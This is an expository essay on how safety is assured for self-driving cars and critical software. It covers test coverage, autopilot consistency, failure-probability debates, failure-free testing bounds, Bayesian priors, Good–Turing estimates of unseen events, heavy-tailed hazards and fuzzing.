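Testers who use a grid assume that small changes in a scenario make small changes in the result. This is often reasonable for mechanical parts. Brakes that stop a car from 100 km/h and from 110 km/h will presumably also work at 105 km/h. Neurohr and colleagues argue that the assumption is unsafe for cameras and other sensors whose data go through machine-learned software, because a minor change in the input can make the software misclassify an object.

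### When passing one test doesn't cover the next

Li and colleagues ran eight openly available autopilots in simulation to check whether one test can represent others. The autopilots had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction when another vehicle had priority, and the researchers varied how much room they had. Testers who try only the hardest cases assume that an autopilot that gets through safely with little room will also get through safely with more.

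Five of the eight autopilots didn't behave this way. They passed a harder test but crashed or stopped unnecessarily in an easier one. All four end-to-end AI autopilots had unsafe failures of this kind, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests for the affected types of manoeuvre. Of the four autopilots with separate modules for separate tasks, only Apollo had such failures.

The researchers also restarted tests partway through. In one test, the Carla autopilot began at 5 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 m, and kept accelerating across a junction, which it cleared before the other vehicle arrived. They then started a new test from the 2.7 m point, with the car at the same position and speed and the other vehicle where it had been at that moment. This time the car accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided. Passing the first test therefore did not show that the autopilot would avoid a collision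 when started from a situation it had already driven through safely.

Braking had the same problem in seven of the eight autopilots. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Much of the difference may be the ordinary delay before a car starts braking, since 26 m is just under a second's travel at that speed. The difference still matters for coverage, because a tester who recorded only position and speed would treat the two situations as one.

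These were simulations of open autopilots in simple encounters, and commercial cars may do better. One test can still represent others if the autopilot meets three conditions identified by Li and colleagues. It must behave consistently between hard and easy cases, continue a manoeuvre in the same way when restarted partway through, and brake and accelerate in a way that varies regularly with speed. For such an autopilot, a few tests near the limit of what is possible represent a whole region, and a ratio of areas is a valid measure of coverage. The researchers recommend designing autopilots to have these properties, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee consistency in an end-to-end AI system.

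A developer who reports volume coverage should therefore have to show that the car has these properties. Checking takes fairly little work, since it mostly means making some passed tests easier, or restarting them halfway, and seeing whether the car still passes.

### Cheaper labels and better comparisons

Calculating any of these percentages requires labelled recordings, and labelling is slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that does it automatically. The researchers started with a catalogue of conflicts between road users, such as rear-end near-collisions, from a large American study of human drivers. A vision-language model learned 68 of these conflict types from labelled examples, then labelled 80,000 scenes from a fleet of automated cars. The researchers trained the small model to reproduce those labels from data that the cars' own software had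 already computed.

SCOUT labels a scene in 7.3 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed labels, is 0.80 out of 1, against 0.84 for the larger model. At this speed, a developer can search an entire fleet's recordings for rare scenario types to use in testing or training.

The errors matter most for the rarest types. Suppose a type of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the model wrongly reports it in one scene out of 1,000. It would seem to have occurred 90 times, and a developer who wanted ten examples would stop looking. De Gelder and colleagues warn that false detections can affect their own metrics in this way. The catalogue is also based on observations of human drivers, so it may have no label for a mistake that only automated cars make.

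Catalogue coverage is most useful for showing engineers which scenarios to film or simulate next. If they have only 12 examples of a vehicle changing lanes to the right while the ego vehicle also changes lanes, they know to collect more. Adolph and colleagues do something similar for a simulated junction, where a car exchanges information with a traffic light and a roadside pedestrian detector. They list the possible states of each and match 9,484 simulated drives to the combinations to see which need more tests. These uses don't require a complete catalogue. Researchers who want to estimate how many scenario types are still missing need other tools, such as the coupon collector model from probability theory.

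A fixed catalogue also makes tests comparable if everyone uses the same one. If two companies write their own, the one that reports 85% may just have written a more demanding list than the one that reports 100%. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the categories, the tags, n and the size of the steps. De Gelder and colleagues do not say what score is enough. Successive versions of one car are easier to compare, because a scenario that the old software passed and the new software fails needs attention whatever the overall percentage.

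## Whether design flaws can be given a probability

A catalogue score doesn't show how often a car will fail, which is what passengers and regulators mostly want to know. ISO 21448's calculation for emergency braking does produce a rate, but only by treating false activations as random events, like punctures, when each false activation comes from a fixed flaw in the design. Software that receives the same input in the same internal state does the same thing every time, so it is unclear what its failure probability would measure.

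### A fixed flaw in a changing world

Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering in London, has given much the same answer since the 1980s. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Jensen, 2015) reproduces a message in which Littlewood agrees that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur. The uncertainty is about when those circumstances will next occur.

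Take the kettle that boils dry when its lid is open. If people leave it open in one boil out of 10,000, and nothing else goes wrong, then a boil picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. In general,

p = Σ P(x), summed over every x in F

where F is the set of situations in which the system fails and P(x) is the probability of meeting situation x in use. F depends on the design and stays the same until somebody changes the design. P is the operational profile, and it depends on the users. In a country where cooks heat soup with the lid open one time in ten, p rises to 0.1 although the kettle is identical. A failure probability therefore describes a system in a particular kind of use, never the system alone.

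Tudor (2015), replying in the same discussion, still insisted that software either works in its context of use or doesn't. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, had already accepted part of each view in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They agreed that a program considered alone is either correct or incorrect, but pointed out that its surroundings supply inputs at random, so the system as a whole makes errors at random. People accept this reasoning for dice, giving each face a probability of one in six even though a die thrown in exactly the same way would land the same way.

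That deals with the logical puzzle, but in practice someone must also know the operational profile well enough to calculate with it. Jensen, who has worked on military systems for decades, doubts that probability can describe software failures in combat, where they are interdependent and chaotic. When an enemy chooses the inputs, they aren't drawn from a profile.

### What the number can hide

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy", even in peacetime. She argues that organisations usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer acceptable, so the old systems' records are a poor guide to the new one. Even if the design never changes, people start to use the system differently.

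She also holds that almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, often omissions, and that rigorous programming does nothing to correct them. One example is the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), a requirement allowed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight, and the resulting delay contributed to the accident. The software didn't fail if failure means departing from the specification.

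In Leveson's example, the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter gave loss of external communications a relatively low likelihood, although a loss of communication had been part of the 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down Black Hawks. The assessors had relied on duplicated hardware, rigorous software development and correct responses from crews. A low likelihood in such an assessment may only mean that nobody considered the more likely causes.

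Testers can partly answer this objection by counting harmful outcomes instead of departures from the specification. The Warsaw landing then counts as a failure, and the conditions that led to it have a probability like any others. But this works only for harm testers can recognise, and it doesn't help when the operational profile is unknown.

Leveson would prefer to base likelihood on the strength of the controls against each scenario. Designers can act on this, but somebody still has to decide when the controls are strong enough. Littlewood points out in his message that society asks how safe a system is, so an engineer who rejects failure probabilities needs another way to answer.

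### Leap years and GPS jammers

Daniels and Tudor criticize the usual statistical model, in which every run of a program has the same chance of failing. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. In another example, a counter overflows after 65,535 correct runs. They conclude that the model makes engineers overconfident.

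The arithmetic supports the model better than they suggest. After 35,040 failure-free hours, an engineer may claim with 95% confidence that the program fails no more than once in about 11,700 hours, by a rule explained below. A program that fails once every leap year fails about once in 35,000 hours, so the claim is true. It does not mean that the program is correct or that it will not fail tomorrow.

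A thousand copies running through the same four years log 35 million hours, so the same rule would allow a claim of no more than one failure in 11.7 million hours. That claim is wrong by a factor of more than 300, because every copy covered the same dates.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake because the testers needed a proper sample of the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that the examples don't meet the model's conditions. Both replies are correct, but the testers can sample dates only if they suspect that the date matters.

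Developers sometimes don't know what their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Hours logged with good reception would have been no evidence of how the program behaved without it, and nobody would have thought to record the reception.

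Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the records. A similar distribution is not enough, because a single new input could be the key combination that puts the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops performing its safety function.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini agree that it doesn't suit every system, but defend it for systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Such a system might go a year between demands, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next.

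### How the standards divide

IEC 61508 is an attempt to accommodate both views. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failure and mostly prescribes ways of working for systematic failure. As Ladkin and Littlewood quote it, the standard defines safety integrity as the probability of a system "satisfactorily performing the specified safety functions" in given conditions over a given time. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that operates continuously at SIL 4 must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

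Software that carries out the function inherits the function's SIL, but developers don't have to show that the software achieves the corresponding failure rate. They follow recommended development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, and know of very few cases where anyone has demonstrated the rate to an assessor's satisfaction.

An annex to the standard shows how to calculate a rate from operating history, though only as guidance. Ladkin and Littlewood complain that developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In one scenario, a client has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, which looks like more than enough for SIL 3. But the client would also have to show that the new application will supply the same distribution of inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could do that.

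DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, avoids such numbers. It assigns software a level according to how serious a failure would be, and more serious levels require developers to meet more objectives, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that development to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard explains that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

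This leaves a gap in the argument for the aircraft. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and meeting 71 objectives isn't evidence of any particular rate. Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that citing it is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. The record also leaves out accidents like the one at Warsaw, where the requirements were flawed.

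### The limits of failure-free testing

The calculation that gave 750,000 km for emergency braking also works in reverse. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, testers who have seen none in n hours can claim with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3/n

The "95%" means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

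The rule works the same way for hours, miles or demands. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied it to American road deaths, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
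|---|---|
| A model gives harmful output on less than 1% of prompts like those tested | 299 prompts |
| A reactor protection system fails on less than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| A car causes no more deaths per mile than the US average | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure during the aircraft test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion, even if the engineers did not change the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so it is not excessive.

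Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the program would need to run for over a million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would need 114 years. They also checked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs from a program. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Easily triggered bugs tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

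Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing would be enough even for their target. This exception applies to reactor protection. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the software in the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement.

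The software could have such a modest target because Sizewell B had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Splitting a demanding target between two systems makes each part testable, but two failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 multiply to 1 in a million only if the systems fail independently. Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. A hard-wired backup is probably less likely to share a programmer's mistake, though it could still share a mistake about what protection the reactor needs.

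There is no single number beyond which testing becomes useless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people kept attributing such a number to them. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993, but the result then depends more on whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

### Starting from a belief

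Anyone who wants to claim more than the tests alone allow needs other evidence. Bayesian statistics offers one way to include it. An assessor states a belief about the failure rate before the test, and the results then strengthen or weaken that belief.

Watching a system run without failing justifies little confidence in its future reliability unless the observer starts with a useful prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) modelled an observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees a system run for t hours without failing. The observer should then give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

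Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Careful development can't show that a program fails once in a billion hours rather than once in a million, but it can make people more confident that there is nothing in the program to fail. If c is that confidence, and a faulty program would fail on each flight with probability q, then after r flights without failure the chance that the next m flights also go well is

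[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^r]

Suppose c is 0.9, and r and m are both 1,000. Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor picks the value that gives the worst answer. If q were large, the faults would probably have shown up in the first 1,000 flights. If it were tiny, the next 1,000 would be safe anyway. The worst value is in between, at about 1 in 1,400. A faulty program would then have a 48.7% chance of surviving 1,000 flights and a 23.7% chance of surviving 2,000, which gives

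(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974

So the next 1,000 flights have at least a 97.4% chance of all going well, compared with 50% for the ignorant observer. However many flights follow, the chance that all of them go well never drops below 90%. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how regulators can approve an aircraft type after roughly 1,000 test flights when it may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights. In effect, approval covers the first few months of a small fleet, and experience from those months supports the next few.

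This is a plausible explanation of what regulators do, but it isn't enough reason to board the aircraft, because 97.4% leaves a 2.6% chance of a catastrophic failure within 1,000 flights. Raising c to 0.99 reduces that chance to about 0.25%. The worst-case risk in this example is roughly a quarter of the original doubt, 1 − c, so that doubt has to be very small before the aircraft carries passengers.

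A c that high is hard to justify. A formula in the 1993 paper gives the next project a 90% chance of success if nothing was known about the development method beforehand and it has since succeeded 8 times out of 8. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row on similar projects, and each project needs years of service before anyone can call it a success. The calculation also assumes that "fault-free" includes having no faults in the requirements. MCAS did what its specification required, so a definition limited to programming errors would have counted it as fault-free.

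### Conservative priors and sound arguments

Perfection is a demanding standard for a self-driving car, and conservative Bayesian inference, a broader family of methods that includes the calculation above, lets an assessor start with a weaker belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observe that few people could honestly draw a complete curve of their beliefs about a failure rate, but they might defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is below this target". Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

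Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than the average driver, and an assessor wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as the average. Assume that nobody dies during the test. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues then gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the car met its target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

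An undecided assessor needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and a sceptic needs more. The saving in the first row comes entirely from the 90%, which somebody has to justify with evidence such as simulation or verified safety subsystems. The method also assumes that each mile has the same risk, independent of the others. It avoids the unintended consequences of choosing an arbitrary curve, but its result will still be too optimistic if the 90% is overconfident.

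Poor records can also make the estimated probability unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that decides whether to let a car carry out a planned manoeuvre. A log might show four wrong decisions out of 50,000 without recording whether the software intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it conservatively.

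In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for building safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby instead attach probabilities only after establishing that the argument is sound, with evidence supporting each claim and a recorded answer to every defeater, or doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that, by Bloomfield and Rushby's own account, the resulting absolute values for higher-level claims have little significance and are useful only for comparison.

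That restriction is sensible, because a precise probability attached to a bad argument is worse than none. Applying the method to the 787's battery should have made someone ask why runaway would stay in one cell. But to call the argument sound, its reviewers have to assume that they have raised every doubt that matters, and nobody has raised a doubt about an unknown hazard. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an older scheme with the same problem, which reports confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified. A team that thinks of two doubts and resolves both gets a perfect score, as does a team that thinks of ten and resolves all ten, so the score, like catalogue coverage, depends on who wrote the list.

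### What 270 million miles would show

A large fleet can eventually drive as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020. Suppose such a fleet reaches 270 million driverless miles, with 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Injuries are common enough for a record this long to measure their rate well. If a fleet had one injury crash per million miles, it would have about 270 in that distance, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 12%. An error of that size could not turn an 80% reduction into an increase, although the human drivers may not be comparable for other reasons.

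Deaths are much rarer. At the average rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three in 270 million miles. Even if the fleet had caused none, the 3/n rule would only support a claim that its death rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the human average. The low injury rate makes it likely that the cars are far safer than that. But inferring a low death rate from a low injury rate requires assuming that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones.

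Such a record would also cover a succession of software versions. If engineers treated each new version as a new car, after 10 million miles without a death they could claim only that it causes no more than 30 deaths per 100 million miles. To claim more, they need a reason to believe that the update made the car no worse. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to such changes by adding the assessor's beliefs about how the old and new rates are related. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that repeating a full road test for each update is practical. They recommend releasing a car on a reasonable expectation of safety, then watching near misses closely enough to correct problems before deaths accumulate.

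The same reasoning applies to new places and different types of road. Miles driven in one city are only indirect evidence about miles driven in another, and Waymo's freeway suspensions showed that the same is true across road types.

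## Estimating the probability of what has not been seen

A car that moves to a new city may meet kinds of event that never came up in the old one. The unseen mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. Engineers sometimes assume a value for it. Gansch and Adee, for example, model a camera that meets a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and an unknown object with an assumed probability of 0.1. A fleet's records allow a better estimate, because they also contain evidence about what the fleet hasn't met.

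### Counting what appeared once

The usual estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and goes back to their code-breaking in the Second World War, as Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, recounts. If a sample contains n items, and f1 is the number of kinds that occur exactly once, then

unseen mass ≈ f1 / n

Suppose testers note the first 100 objects they find lying in the road:

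| Object | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 41 |
| Tyre | 25 |
| Branch | 17 |
| Dead deer | 9 |
| Ladder | 4 |
| Mattress, sofa, canoe, wheelbarrow | 1 each |

Four of the nine kinds in the table occur only once among the 100 objects, so the next object has about a 4% chance of being a new kind. Treating the observed frequencies as probabilities would put that chance at zero, because the nine kinds account for all 100 objects.

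When the 100 records are shuffled, the last object is new compared with the other 99 only if its kind occurs once in the whole record. Four of the 100 records meet that condition, so the hundredth object had a 4% chance of being new. The chance for the 101st can't be very different, which is why the estimate works.

The unseen mass, which is the probability that the next record is of a new kind, is on average slightly lower than f1/n, the share of records whose kind appears only once. This is because the next record is compared with all n existing records, while each existing record is compared with only the other n − 1. A kind with probability p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the unseen mass averages Σ p(1 − p)^n, while f1/n averages Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a proof that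 the difference is at most 1/n, or one percentage point here.

Luck is a bigger source of error. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the mean squared error is approximately the expected value of

(1/n) × [2·f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)]

where f2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the objects in the road this comes to about 0.0004, and its square root is 0.02, so the estimate is 4% give or take about 2 percentage points. When f1/n is small and few kinds occur twice, the relative error is roughly 1/√f1. An estimate based on four singletons (kinds seen once) could easily be wrong by half, and one based on 100 singletons by a tenth.

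Some guarantees also hold for any distribution. Skorski proved rigorously that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.608/n. With 10,000 records, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. No formula can guarantee a worst case below about 0.25/n, so a better one could reduce that typical error by little more than a third. A bound that holds with 95% confidence is much looser. By the formula that Rajaraman and colleagues quote, a million records guarantee only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth. That is too imprecise to assure a regulator that the unseen mass is below one in a million.

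The estimate also breaks down when f1 is zero, because it then puts the unseen mass at zero. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), which applies the method to software testing, sets f1 to one in such cases. This seems a sensible precaution.

### Waiting for every type to appear

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many football stickers a child must buy before the album is probably full. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses it to decide when a developer can stop looking for new types of traffic scenario.

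The developer sorts recorded scenarios into types and calculates how often each occurs, then adds one imaginary type with an assumed probability and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The developer then finds the number of draws by which 95% of these runs have finished. If the real record contains more scenarios than that and no new type, the developer may stop collecting scenarios.

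| Assumed probability of the missing type | Samples needed at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | about 333,000 |

These numbers are close to 3 divided by the assumed probability, which is the 3/n rule for failure-free testing rearranged. The last one should be nearer 300,000, and two of the four distributions that Hauer and colleagues tried gave about that. The other two gave about 333,000, the right answer for a probability of 0.000009, so the simulation may have a rounding error, though it makes little practical difference.

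Another exception is a distribution for city driving in which half of the 30 known types are very rare. There the rule required about 46,000 samples even when the missing type had a probability of 0.001, because the simulation also had to continue until the rare known types appeared. A developer needs fewer samples than that to rule out a type that common. But a record with many rare types is a reason to expect others that have not been seen, so it is sensible for the rule to require too many samples rather than too few.

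Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions. The fourth came from American driving data that other researchers had already sorted by hand into six types, so the experiment could not discover a seventh. The experiments therefore show how the rule behaves, but they are not evidence that any real catalogue is complete.

The bigger problem is that the developer has to choose the missing type's probability, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult. Even 0.00001 may be too high for a large fleet. Hauer and colleagues also treat a 99% confidence level as a 99% probability that no missing type is more probable than the chosen value. A confidence level doesn't mean that, here or in the 3/n rule. Good–Turing doesn't need an assumed probability, and it estimates the combined probability of all the missing types.

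### A thousand fixes and 99% of the risk

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars, each of which has a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 hazards and meets each once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 hazards and meets each once every 100 billion miles. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles and fix every hazard they find.

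Taking 10,000 miles as one unit of exposure, the test lasts 100,000 units, and the expected results are:

| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each hazard, per unit | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total rate, per unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different hazards found | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Hazards met exactly once | probably none | about 990 |
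| Share of the risk left after the fixes | about 0.005% | 99% |

The engineers on the second car have fixed ten times as many hazards as those on the first, but its average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. To find even half of the hazards, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. Koopman and Wagner warn that a heavy tail may make it too expensive for developers to find enough of the unknown hazards before release.

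The Good–Turing estimate differs sharply between the two cars. For the second, f1/n is 990/100,000, or 0.0099 surprises per unit from hazards not yet seen, which is 99% of the original rate. For the first, it is close to zero. An engineer who knew only the number of surprises or the number of fixes could not tell that the second car's rate had barely fallen.

To use the method this way, the engineers have to keep counting each hazard after they fix it. If they fix each of the first car's hazards when it first appears and then stop recording it, all 100 will look like singletons, and about 10% of the risk will seem to remain when almost none does. For example, they should log every encounter with a white lorry against a bright sky, including those the car handles correctly.

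A fix can help with more than one hazard, which makes testing more effective. If the second car's hazards came in 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member of a family fixed the rest, the billion miles would leave about 37% of the risk instead of 99%. Koopman writes in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that it helps to generalise from observed events to whole classes of unusual situation. But fixes can also achieve less than he assumed in his example. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he notes that retraining may not cure even the problem it was meant to fix, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

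The figures for both cars are invented, and finding out how heavy the tail is on real roads would take real data. Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He now expects too many rare events to catch them all, and thinks robotaxis will need remote human assistants for a long time. Remote assistance works only if the car recognises that it needs help, which he considers an unsolved problem because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A company with a large fleet could publish its number of singletons, which would be better evidence about the tail than its total mileage.

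### When the count misleads

Good–Turing and the coupon collector rule both assume independent draws from a stable distribution over fixed categories.

Driving records are rarely independent. If a car films a loose cow for a minute and the software cuts the film into ten clips, the cow appears ten times in the record and is no longer a singleton. The estimate of the unseen mass falls, although cutting the film added no information. Counting encounters instead of clips would fix this, but a cow that stays by the same road for a week could still be counted several times.

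A stable distribution means the operational profile does not change. Hauer and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps collecting data in flat country is unlikely to find the scenarios typical of mountains.

The assumption about categories is the easiest to overlook. The testers in the example above counted a sofa as one kind of object. If they had also separated objects by colour and orientation, many more kinds would have occurred only once. The estimate would reach 100% if every record were unique, and it would be zero if the only category were "object in the road".

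Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect on real data in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. One of their datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The recordings fall into 14 states when sorted by activity, such as walking or climbing stairs, with an average of 110 recordings per state. Adding the tilt of the sensor makes 44 states, with an average of 35 recordings, and adding the intensity of the movement makes 78, with an average of 20. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, though the recordings were the same.

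Pal and colleagues treat the finer states as closer to reality, so they regard the figures from coarse states as lower bounds. That is reasonable if tilting a sensor changes how the software behaves, but otherwise the extra states only make the data look sparser. For hazards, a natural test is whether one fix would prevent both incidents, in which case they belong to the same kind, though engineers often find that out only after they have made the fix.

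Pal and colleagues emphasise that about 95% of the probability is in states with fewer than five examples, both for a very finely divided set of motion recordings and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They take this agreement as a sign that the problem is general. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose how finely to divide the motion data, and a different choice would have given a different percentage.

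The method is called a Good–Turing framework, but it calculates these results from plug-in frequencies, which set a state's probability to its share of the sample. A state that never appeared therefore gets a probability of zero, and the measure of completely unseen states would be zero for any dataset. This is easy to correct, because the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of states with fewer than five examples is the share of the sample in states with five or fewer. The corrected figure therefore can't be lower than the published one. The recordings also overlap by half, so they aren't independent.

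### Checking the estimate on software

An estimate of the unseen mass is hard to check on the road, because doing so would take as much driving again. It is easier to check in software testing, where programs called fuzzers feed another program millions of partly random inputs and detect crashes. Testers can let the fuzzer keep running and count how often something new turns up.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to catching insects in a rainforest. Ecologists estimate how many of the next insects will belong to a species they haven't caught, and Böhme estimates how many of the next inputs will take a path through the program that no earlier input took. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through a widely used image-processing library in 12 hours. 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7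 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that crashes the program in a new way counts as taking a new path, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input will reveal a new crash.

Discoveries of new paths were about nine times rarer at the 24-hour mark than at the 12-hour mark. Without the estimate, a tester might look at the time since the fuzzer last found a new path and conclude that discoveries were speeding up, because that time had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds.

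Böhme also estimates the total number of paths, using a formula from ecology that adds f1²/(2·f2) to the number already found. The estimate was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the 24-hour estimate. Developers should be even more cautious about estimates of how many scenario types are missing than about estimates of their total probability, because a large number of extremely rare types might barely affect the record.

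Lee and Böhme tested the Good–Turing estimator on eight real programs with purely random inputs. They compared each estimate with the share of runs that reached new code in the next, equally long batch. The estimate was often far too high. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code averaged about 1 in 10,000, and the average error was about 1 in 1,000.

The cause is that one run can reach many connected pieces of code at once. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the hundredth run enters a part of the program that no earlier run had reached. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes an impossible 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one such block, which gives 3/100. Across the eight programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. Similarly, a car that meets a carnival parade may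 record a dozen new kinds of object from one unexpected event.

Overestimating the risk wastes testing time but is cautious. Underestimates occur with the fuzzers that most testers use, which keep any input that reaches new code and vary it to produce more inputs. Each discovery changes the distribution of later inputs, and the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it. Böhme's 2018 experiments with a fuzzer of this type had suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk. A tester who relied on these estimates might stop the fuzzer when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

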